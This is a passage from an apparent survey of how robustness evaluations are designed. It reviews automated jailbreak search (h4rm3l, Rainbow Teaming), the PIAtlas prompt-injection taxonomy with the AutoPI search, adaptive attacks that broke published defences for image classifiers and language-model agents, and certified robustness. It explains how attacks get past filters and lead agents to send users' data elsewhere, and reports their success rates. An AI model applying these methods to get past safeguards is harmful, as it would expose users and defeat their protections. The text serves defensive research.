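Checking for overlap can remove redundant attacks from a list but cannot add new ones. Doumbouya and colleagues built h4rm3l, a small programming language for jailbreaks, to produce new attacks. Its basic unit is a primitive, a function that takes text and returns an altered version. Some primitives encode the text, some translate it, and others rephrase it persuasively or set it inside a role-play. An attack is a program that chains primitives, each with its own settings, so that each one's output becomes the next one's input. Because the program is separate from the request, evaluators can test the same attack on many requests.

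Two primitives are generic. One adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python code on it. Doumbouya and colleagues conclude that the language can express every transformation of a text, and therefore every attack that works through the prompt alone. This makes the space complete, but far too large for any suite to cover. The contents of the suite depend on the search, which repeats five steps:

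1. Pick 15 example programs from a pool that starts with 22 published attacks.
2. Show them to an auxiliary language model, together with the list of primitives, and ask for 20 new programs.
3. Discard invalid programs and apply each of the others to five requests drawn at random from AdvBench, a public collection of requests that models ought to refuse.
4. Send the results to the target model and have GPT-4 sort each reply into refusals, harmful answers to the request, and everything else. The program's score is its share of harmful answers.
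5. Add every program that scores above the pool's average to the pool.

Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways of picking the examples in the first step. Picking at random worked worst. The best method favoured high-scoring programs but varied its picks more in early rounds than in later ones. This method's twenty best programs averaged more than 80 per cent success against GPT-4o by the tenth round.

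Doumbouya and colleagues accepted noisy scores in exchange for speed by testing each program on only five requests. Their search produced 15,891 new programs, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40 per cent, meaning at least two harmful answers out of five. A program with a true success rate of 20 per cent will reach that threshold about 26 per cent of the time, so the 2,656 probably include many weaker attacks that scored well by chance. The judge also makes errors. Its classifications matched the human consensus on 78 per cent of a sample of replies, against 93 per cent for individual human raters, and 28 per cent of the replies it called harmful were not. A search that keeps high-scoring programs will therefore also keep some whose replies the judge wrongly labels harmful.

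In a more careful final comparison, the researchers took the ten best programs for each of six models and ran all sixty on every model, with 50 requests each. They also ran the 22 published attacks. The best attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 90 per cent on Llama 3 70B and 88 per cent on GPT-3.5. For every model, the best generated program beat the best published attack, by 10 to 50 percentage points. The figures for two Claude 3 models, 82 and 44 per cent, are not comparable with the others because Anthropic had noticed the experiment and added filters to the researchers' account. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have since replaced them, but the study showed that recombining known parts can produce attacks much stronger than the originals.

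Human work on the components contributed much of that strength. When Doumbouya and colleagues restricted the search to the two generic primitives, the average for its twenty best programs stayed below 70 per cent even after 80 rounds. The primitives could still express any attack in principle, but the search no longer found the best ones. The initial examples mattered as well. The search produced several text-scrambling schemes that were not among the 22 published attacks, but Doumbouya and colleagues think similar schemes in the examples probably inspired these. They also suspect that the primitives' names affect the results, because the auxiliary model uses them as hints.

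### Filling a grid of categories

A search that rewards only success can produce many versions of one attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) prevented this by requiring its search to fill a grid. One axis lists ten kinds of risk, such as violence or fraud, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role-play or appeals to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. Searching for the best solution in each of many categories is called quality-diversity search.

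In each round, the search picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to write a new prompt for, usually one where it has had little success. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the search discards it. Otherwise the target model answers the new prompt, and a second language model, the judge, compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

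After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models, and 98 per cent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now long out of date. Moving prompts between cells helped, as the search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or only revised prompts within their own cells. A prompt that works for one kind of risk is often a good starting point for another.

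The 92 per cent is the share of cells that ended with a working prompt, not the chance that an attack succeeds. The 2,000 rounds allow an average of 20 candidates per cell. If each candidate had an independent 12 per cent chance of working, and the judge always kept one that did, 92 per cent of cells would still end with a working prompt.

A filled cell shows that at least one working attack exists for that combination, while a cell without a working prompt shows only that this search did not find one in the rounds it ran. The cell's label is also uncertain, because Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell before the mutator writes the prompt. They deliberately don't check the result with a classifier, since classifiers make mistakes. A prompt in the role-play column is therefore one that the mutator was asked to write as role-play. Damianakis and Psounis later tested how well such instructions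 work in AutoPI, their own search for prompt injections. Of 132 successful attacks written to instruction, 73 per cent contained the specific form requested and 85 per cent belonged to the right broad class. A grid labelled by instruction may therefore look fuller than it is.

People chose both axes and all twenty categories, and wrote separate example prompts to teach the mutator each style. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt that qualifies for a cell instead of only the best, which makes the suite larger. *RainbowPlus* still uses risk categories and attack styles as its axes, and starts from prompts from existing benchmarks.

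Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, require their search for attack prompts to keep coverage above a set level. They score each prompt on how strongly it exposes each category of weakness, and count a category as covered if at least one prompt scores above that category's threshold. Coverage is the share of categories that are covered, so a model with no weakness in some category can never receive full coverage, however thoroughly the evaluators test it. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they report 47 weaknesses across all six categories, against 12 for human experts with the same number of queries. These are their own figures for a single model, and the count depends on their detector and thresholds.

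### Searching with a taxonomy

Grids such as Rainbow Teaming's take their categories from lists that people found useful. Damianakis and Psounis tried to derive theirs for PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They hold the attacker's request fixed, such as getting an email assistant to send notes to an outsider, and ask what else in the hidden text the attacker could change to make the assistant comply. In a simplified account of how a language model handles an instruction, they distinguish six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation it describes and the form of answer it demands. Each part defines a class of attack, and the six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

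Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes an approximation and set four conditions for adding another. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, must not fit as a technique within an existing class, must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and must need its own kind of defence. To test the six classes, they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh.

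The test is weaker than it sounds because 709 of those categories fell outside the taxonomy. PIAtlas covers how an attacker builds the text, but not how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants the model to do, or how the attacker found the text. An apparent counterexample can therefore be excluded as out of scope. These exclusions matter in practice, since Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen real incidents and found that the decisive trick was often the delivery. A class also requires three sources, so a truly new mechanism cannot become one until it has appeared several times.

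The taxonomy does reveal gaps in existing benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis used it to label the benchmarks' attacks, counting a class as present if at least 5 per cent of a benchmark's attack templates used it. Two popular benchmarks for AI agents, ASB and InjecAgent, covered two of the six classes, and AgentDojo covered four. None of the three had a template that worked by inventing a false situation. The missing classes included common ones. In a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant, 69 per cent of sampled templates disguised the instruction's wording or form, compared with 5 per cent in the hand-made benchmarks.

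AutoPI uses this map to search for attacks. For each scenario, it may first try a published attack. It then asks a language model to write one short attack for each sub-technique in the taxonomy, based on the sub-technique's definition and, usually, an example. When one of these attacks fails, a judge model diagnoses why, and the generator writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique. The version Damianakis and Psounis tested had 132 sub-techniques, which gives at most $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts per scenario. The search covers the taxonomy by trying every sub-technique, however poorly the previous ones did, unless an attack succeeds and ends the search for that scenario. It therefore achieves coverage without rewarding variety.

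Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with searches built to maximise success, using the 949 scenarios of AgentDojo and the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance and draws on it, while Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by trial and error. After each run, three independent calls to another language model labelled the successful attacks, with no indication of which search had written them. Coverage is the share of taxonomy entries for which at least one attack succeeded. In the runs used for the success rates, no search used more computing than AutoPI's full sweep. The coverage figures come from longer runs.

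| Search | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep with variants | 31 | 78 | 42.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep without variants | 26 | 54 | 24.4 |
| AutoPI, variants of one published attack | 20 | 35 | 68.2 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but mostly in one way, as more than 99 per cent of its successes included a claim of authority. Within AutoPI, too, elaborating one good published attack broke more scenarios than sweeping the taxonomy but used fewer techniques. Climbing the Hill is better for measuring how easily a model breaks, while the full sweep is more informative about how many separate weaknesses need repair.

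Since AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that measures its coverage, its lead could be partly circular. Damianakis and Psounis tested this by comparing 98 successes from each search. AutoPI's average fell to 22.9 techniques, against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, by comparing numerical representations of the attack texts. AutoPI and PIMiner were about level with one language model's representations, and PIMiner was ahead with another's. On the scenarios that the published attack had failed to break, AutoPI led by both measures. Its advantage in variety is probably real, but smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

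On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, the order reversed. In samples of eight successful attacks from each search, PIMiner's attacks used 16.9 different techniques and AutoPI's used 8.8. Small samples favour PIMiner because it combines about five techniques in each attack, while AutoPI uses fewer than two. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AutoPI succeeded in five of the six classes and Climbing the Hill succeeded in four. But AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios and Climbing the Hill only five, so a single attack could change the comparison.

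These figures also show why counting only successful techniques is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a model. AutoPI ran the same sweep with the same number of attempts against both models, but its technique coverage was 31 out of 34 against Qwen and 9 out of 34 against Haiku, mostly because the targets differ. To report how much of the space a suite exercises, an evaluator would need to count the techniques tried as well as those that worked.

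### Whether generation removes human choice

All of these methods still depend on human judgement, because designers decide which components exist, how to divide the categories and which judge to trust. Mistakes in these decisions can do more damage than a poor choice of attack, such as leaving Kaleidoscope out of a suite, because a taxonomy that omits a category excludes every attack in it. The coverage figure will not show the omission, since it is calculated only from the categories in the taxonomy. A search could cover all of PIAtlas without testing any new way of delivering an attack.

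Coverage also depends on how finely the attacks are categorised, so a coverage figure means little without the list of categories. AutoPI's successful attacks against Qwen cover 100 per cent of the classes, 91 per cent of the techniques and 59 per cent of the sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis accept that other divisions are possible, and that merging two of their six classes would still make sense.

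Even small procedural decisions affect what a search appears to find. AutoPI first tries the techniques its designers think most promising and leaves most methods of disguise until near the end. Because it normally stops after one success, early techniques get credit for breaking scenarios that later ones might also have broken.

Much of the rule is not written down. h4rm3l, Rainbow Teaming and AutoPI use a language model to turn a component or category into an actual attack, and nobody can list what that model is likely to write or overlook. The model may also refuse. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's generator produced no usable text for 24 per cent of the sweep's attempts because it refused some of the attackers' goals, which left parts of the space empty for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

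Different generated suites can also reflect the same design assumptions, much as curated suites share attacks. Rainbow Teaming and *RainbowPlus* both adapted their risk categories from the taxonomy of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. If a model appears safe on both, both may have missed whatever that taxonomy leaves out.

Renewing a suite also has a drawback. If the search adapts to its target, each model faces a different test, so differences in score may reflect how well each search went. Doumbouya and colleagues reduced this problem by running the best programs for each model on all six models. They found that attacks tailored to one model were rarely as effective on the others. A model that nobody had targeted could therefore look safer than it was, which is one reason other researchers concentrate on attacks designed for a particular defence.

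Proponents can accept most of these points and still prefer generation, because it makes the remaining choices explicit enough to criticise. Readers who distrust a generated suite can add a primitive to h4rm3l or a row to a grid, rerun the search and see whether the conclusion still holds. With ImageNet-UA, they can drop Kaleidoscope and recalculate the average, but they have no list of what else the designers considered. Doumbouya and colleagues learned how much their hand-made primitives mattered by removing them, and Laugros and colleagues checked their scores on a second network. Damianakis and Psounis publish their conditions for revising the taxonomy. AutoPI accepts any other taxonomy in a suitable format, but they have not yet tried one, so nobody knows how far its results depend on those six classes.

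This reply is a good defence of generation as a way to find weaknesses and compare methods, but it gives less support to a claim about unknown attacks. A search favours attacks that work and includes the rest with unknown probability, so its success rate is not an estimate for the whole space. The statistical methods for estimating missing mass, the total probability of kinds of outcome not yet seen, need a fixed sampling procedure. Evaluators could create one by drawing programs at random from h4rm3l's primitives, with stated probabilities, but most of the resulting attacks would be weak. Even then, the estimate would not cover an attacker who uses a component not on the list, or a combination that the procedure would almost never produce.

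## The case for designing attacks after the defence

Evaluators can finish a curated or sampled suite before they have seen the defence they will test. Real attackers can study the finished defence, find what its developers overlooked and build an attack around it. Researchers who give most weight to adaptive attacks conclude that no suite fixed beforehand, whether hand-picked or generated, can show that a defence will withstand the next attack. They want evaluators to design attacks after the defence is complete.

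In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that the attacker should know how the defence works and be limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, someone has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test data used to evaluate a trained model. A held-out attack can also surprise the developers, but nobody designed it with their defence in mind.

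Cryptographers have long worked on the principle that attackers know the design. Carlini and colleagues let a defence depend on a secret only if the developers can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key can meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the outputs with what the model should have produced. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on computing power. They do not count a defence as more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

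An attack that broke earlier defences may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with security. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven made it hard to calculate which pixel changes would increase the error, for example by adding randomness. Pictures that would fool the classifier still existed, and attacks adjusted to each defence found them, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

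The developers of one randomised defence reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another team combined adversarial training with a new way of representing pixel values, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under an attack they had adapted themselves. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent or so that adversarial training achieved alone.

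The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The nine were all the conference's defences that claimed to resist a fully informed attacker without offering a mathematical proof. The failure rate of seven in nine therefore covers a whole year's papers of that type, which makes it more informative than a count of hand-picked failures.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

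When evaluators try several attacks on one defence, Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each picture by the attack that does the most damage on it. Averaging the results of each attack separately can hide a complete failure, as an invented example with three pictures shows.

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Right under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | wrong | right | right | no |
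| Ship | right | wrong | right | no |
| Truck | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

Each attack leaves two pictures in three correctly classified, so both the average attack and the worst single attack give a score of 67 per cent. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each picture fools the classifier every time. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the classifier is right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 when it is wrong, then

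$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a} f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)) .$$

The left side is the per-picture score, which is 0 in the example, and the right side is the score under the worst single attack.

Scoring by picture suits adaptive evaluation because researchers usually try many attacks that fail. A fourth attack that fooled the classifier on no pictures would raise the average in the example to 75 per cent but leave the per-picture score at zero. Carlini and colleagues note that, in practice, the score against the strongest single attack is often close to the per-picture score. They still prefer the per-picture score, partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which each defence does better against a different attack.

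Results for individual pictures can also reveal a faulty attack. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers. If the attacker with less access fools the classifier on many pictures that the other could not, the full-access attack is faulty, and its low success rate is poor evidence of robustness.

### Thirteen defences that had passed their developers' tests

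Developers soon began to test their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these defences were robust.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* evaluates thirteen defences that had recently been accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each was chosen to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two were expected to fail in the same way, only one was included. The paper reports on every defence initially selected, including any that proved hard to break. But the thirteen were not a random sample, so their failure rate is not an estimate for all defences.

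Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences within the threat models the developers had stated. They write that almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, although in their case studies they found no such analysis for three of the defences. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the thirteen. The attacks could change each pixel by about 8 of 255 brightness steps, or by 2 to 3 steps for Ensemble Diversity.

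| Defence | Main idea | Under the developers' attacks (%) | Under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combine classifiers trained on different tasks | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combine classifiers trained to differ | 48.4 | 0 |
| Mixup Inference | Blend the input with other pictures | about 57 | 43.9 |
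| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the picture | about 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Train a separate detector for each category | 55 | 37 |

Some of the defended models still have substantial accuracy in the last column, but not always because of the defence. The classifier behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5 per cent without the defence, so blending in other pictures added almost nothing. ME-Net seems to have made its classifier weaker, since adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40 per cent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's training was probably too weak to prepare the model for a strong one.

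Some evaluations failed for simple reasons. In the original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, several attacks ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent. They then ran the attack for 250 steps, which lowered accuracy to 10 per cent, and three repetitions lowered it to 7 per cent. A second type of attack, also repeated, fooled the classifier on all the remaining pictures.

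Asymmetrical Adversarial Training was a harder case. Its developers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. They then noticed that the developers' attack wasted its allowance of small pixel changes by targeting the detectors for every wrong category at once, when an attacker needs to fool only one. Attacking one category at a time reduced accuracy from 55 to 37 per cent, and from 30 to 11 per cent for another version of the defence.

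Tramèr and colleagues conclude from cases like these that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They write that the key component of an adaptive attack is a suitable goal, and finding one often meant working out which part of a defence mattered. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues drew six recurring lessons from the thirteen cases but found no strategy that would have worked on all of them, and one of their attacks succeeded even though they knowingly ignored one of the lessons when designing it.

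### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Developers commonly test a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Others run a general-purpose search with little computing power and do not adapt it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences. Three of the defences change the wording or arrangement of the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate filter to detect malicious text. The last two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden test the model must pass.

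Nasr and colleagues used four classes of attack. Each repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and revises them. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and is rewarded in further training for those that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates so far. In the fourth class, people write the attacks by hand. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

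Most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request tested. The table shows attack success rates for seven defences, each paired with two commercial models from 2025, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template, and the evolutionary search had up to 800 attempts per scenario.

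| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search (%) | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack (%) | GPT-5 Mini, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

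The columns for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly what a fixed attack can miss. The fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the search broke the undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios. An evaluator relying on the fixed attack would have considered the undefended model secure and every defence equally good.

The same columns also show that the search never reached 90 per cent success against GPT-5 Mini, which qualifies the headline result. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, lowered the search's success against that model from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. The filter PIGuard gave Gemini the best protection in the table, but Gemini completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 per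 cent without it.

The study also left out a promising type of defence, in which an AI agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, so an injection cannot change which actions the agent takes. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but the omission means their twelve successes do not show that every type of defence fails.

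### People against the automated search

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

That comparison favours people because it uses the best result from a crowd but only a single run of the search. Results varied widely between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled individual and the search therefore performed fairly similarly, and much of the crowd's advantage may have come from the number and variety of people trying.

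Counting a defence as broken after one success can hide a large difference in the effort an attack takes. MELON runs an agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before answering, 11.1 per cent of participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. MELON failed by the competition's standard, but it made successful submissions about 28 times rarer.

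Even this measure is unreliable, because participants differed in skill and chose how often to try. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions got past the PromptGuard filter, while 9.3 per cent succeeded without a filter. Adding the filter probably didn't help attackers that much, so the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge and how they practised.

### Repeated attacks on Gemini

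*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a set of automated adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini during development. In the main scenario, an attacker plants instructions in an email or document so that Gemini will send the user's private information elsewhere. The attacker knows neither that information nor the exact conversation, so the evaluators develop each attack on invented conversations and private details, then measure its success on different ones. They concentrate on injections that work in many contexts, because an attacker could use one against many people with little effort.

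Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on Google's fixed test set. Adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks, though they do not consider it sufficient on its own. They also found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. A good result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and this is a practical reason to keep repeating the attacks.

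Google's goal is more modest than that of Athalye and colleagues. Shi and colleagues at Google say that nobody can list every possible attack, so they do not claim that Gemini is truly robust. They aim to make attacks harder and more expensive by protecting several layers of the system. Athalye and colleagues would not call a defence more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

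Nasr and colleagues explain when the computation an attack requires should count in a defence's favour. Cryptography is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable security. But someone trying to defraud many users may give up long before running a day of computation for each attack. Evidence that attacks require more computation can therefore support a claim that a system will suffer fewer successful attacks, but not a claim that it will resist a determined attacker.

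### How much of the adapting can a program do?

Much of what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand looks like routine tuning that a program could do. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, can already expose a classifier that looks robust only because an earlier attack was weak, as it did with DINOv2. It might also have exposed Ensemble Diversity, because larger steps, longer runs and repetition were enough to lower that defence's accuracy from 48 to 7 per cent.

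A fixed package is less useful when the defence changes what the attacker has to achieve. Some of the thirteen defences reject suspicious inputs as well as classifying pictures, so an attack that fools only the classifier may still fail. Someone has to notice the check and include it in the attack's goal. Developers can also keep testing against a public package until their defence passes, as they can with any suite fixed in advance.

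Language models can automate more of the process because they can read a description of the defence. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper. The model's first proposals against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test to detect injections, all failed. Midway through training, the model found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

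The evolutionary search also adapted to MELON, succeeding in 76 per cent of scenarios on the open model Llama 3.3 70B without information about how the defence worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of MELON, it soon found injections whose effects differed between the agent's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

People still chose a type of search for each defence, decided how to score its proposals and checked the successful attacks by hand. The scoring was a source of error. Against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, the program raised its score by repeating a string many times. The repetition exploited a known tendency of language models and gave no meaningful evidence about the defence.

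These results weaken the conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. By 2025, a program could read about a defence, try an attack, learn from the result and change its approach, as Tramèr and colleagues had done themselves. But people still chose the goal in the 2025 experiments, and Tramèr and colleagues had described a suitable goal as the key component of an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues also looked over the strategies that the evolutionary search had used and noticed none that was completely new.

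### When an adaptive attack fails

A single working attack refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how they were applied. They advise evaluators to try a new attack on a model already known to be weak, and to double the number of steps and check that the success rate does not rise.

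Tramèr and colleagues used similar checks on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. Doubling the attack's steps to 200 and starting from ten different points lowered the defence's accuracy by only one more percentage point. They thought a much better attack was unlikely, partly because the defence was simple and showed no sign of hiding the direction an attack should take. Their checks were good evidence that this attack had reached its limit, but could not rule out a different attack doing better.

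The result also depends on how long the evaluator is willing to keep trying. An evaluator who had stopped the Data Sentinel attack before the middle of its training would have reported a robust defence. Independent evaluation is slow, too. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences as testing them, and that in 2019 there was about one paper re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones. Developers therefore do much of the adaptive testing themselves, and although they know their defence best, they may not want to break it.

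Differences in attackers' effort make adaptive results hard to compare. If one defence falls to 37 per cent accuracy and another to 11, the first may be stronger, or its attackers may have missed a better attack. Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they used different benchmarks and methods. Common suites such as ImageNet-UA and HarmBench make comparison easier, but their attacks are not tailored to each defence. Someone choosing between two defences could compare them on a common suite and then commission an adaptive attack on the one that does better.

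For claims about unknown attacks, adaptive evaluation has one clear advantage over held-out attacks, which is that it tests a defence on inputs someone created after the defence was finished, specifically to defeat it. However, Tramèr and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both broke defences by adapting known methods. Surviving such attacks would show that a defence can resist familiar mechanisms tailored to it, but it could still fail against a mechanism nobody had thought of.

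The threat model also limits what these attacks can show, because an adaptive attacker looks for weaknesses only within it. The more successful of the two adversarially trained classifiers in the 2018 study was still 47 per cent accurate when attackers could make small changes to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claim, but they noted that training on such changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of distortion.

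## The case for mathematical bounds instead of attack suites

The failure of a carefully adapted attack does not rule out a better one that would succeed. Researchers who favour mathematical bounds see this gap in both hand-picked and generated suites. Drawing conclusions about untested attacks from tested ones requires a premise connecting the two, and test results alone do not supply it. These researchers want that premise stated explicitly, either as a theorem or as an exact set of inputs that the attacker may use.

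Certified robustness is the most direct form of mathematical bound. The threat model defines a set of altered pictures around each original, and a proof shows that the classifier gives the same answer for all of them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as replacing empirical evaluation with a formal implication. The proof covers every way of searching the set, including methods nobody has invented yet. If DINOv2 had been certified against small pixel changes, AutoAttack could not have found the damaging ones that a weaker search had missed. The certificate would not cover a sticker, which lies outside the set.

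### What a certificate covers

Randomised smoothing is the main way to certify large image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to build a new classifier $g$ from any existing classifier $f$. To classify a picture $x$, $g$ makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and returns the category that $f$ chooses most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ chooses the winning category with probability at least $p_A$ and any other category with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every picture whose $L_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

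$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. Within that limit, an attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each.

The proof works because altering a picture shifts its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary between $f$'s categories is a flat surface perpendicular to the shift. A shift of size $d$ then lowers the winning category's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, at which point $g$'s answer may change.

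The theorem assumes nothing about $f$ except these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probabilities cannot support a wider guarantee, because for any alteration larger than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. The set this method can certify is therefore exactly a ball in $L_2$ distance.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Their method had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if $f$ gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

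A certificate shows that a classifier's answer will not change, but not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a picture an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong category. A classifier that answered "cat" to everything would receive a certificate for every picture. In tests, researchers avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. A company using the classifier cannot do this because it does not know the right answers.

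Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to look, and that $L_p$ limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Stickers fall even further outside these limits. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by 100 brightness steps has an $L_2$ size of about 34, while researchers usually report ImageNet certificates for radii of 3 or less.

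### Certified accuracy in 2026

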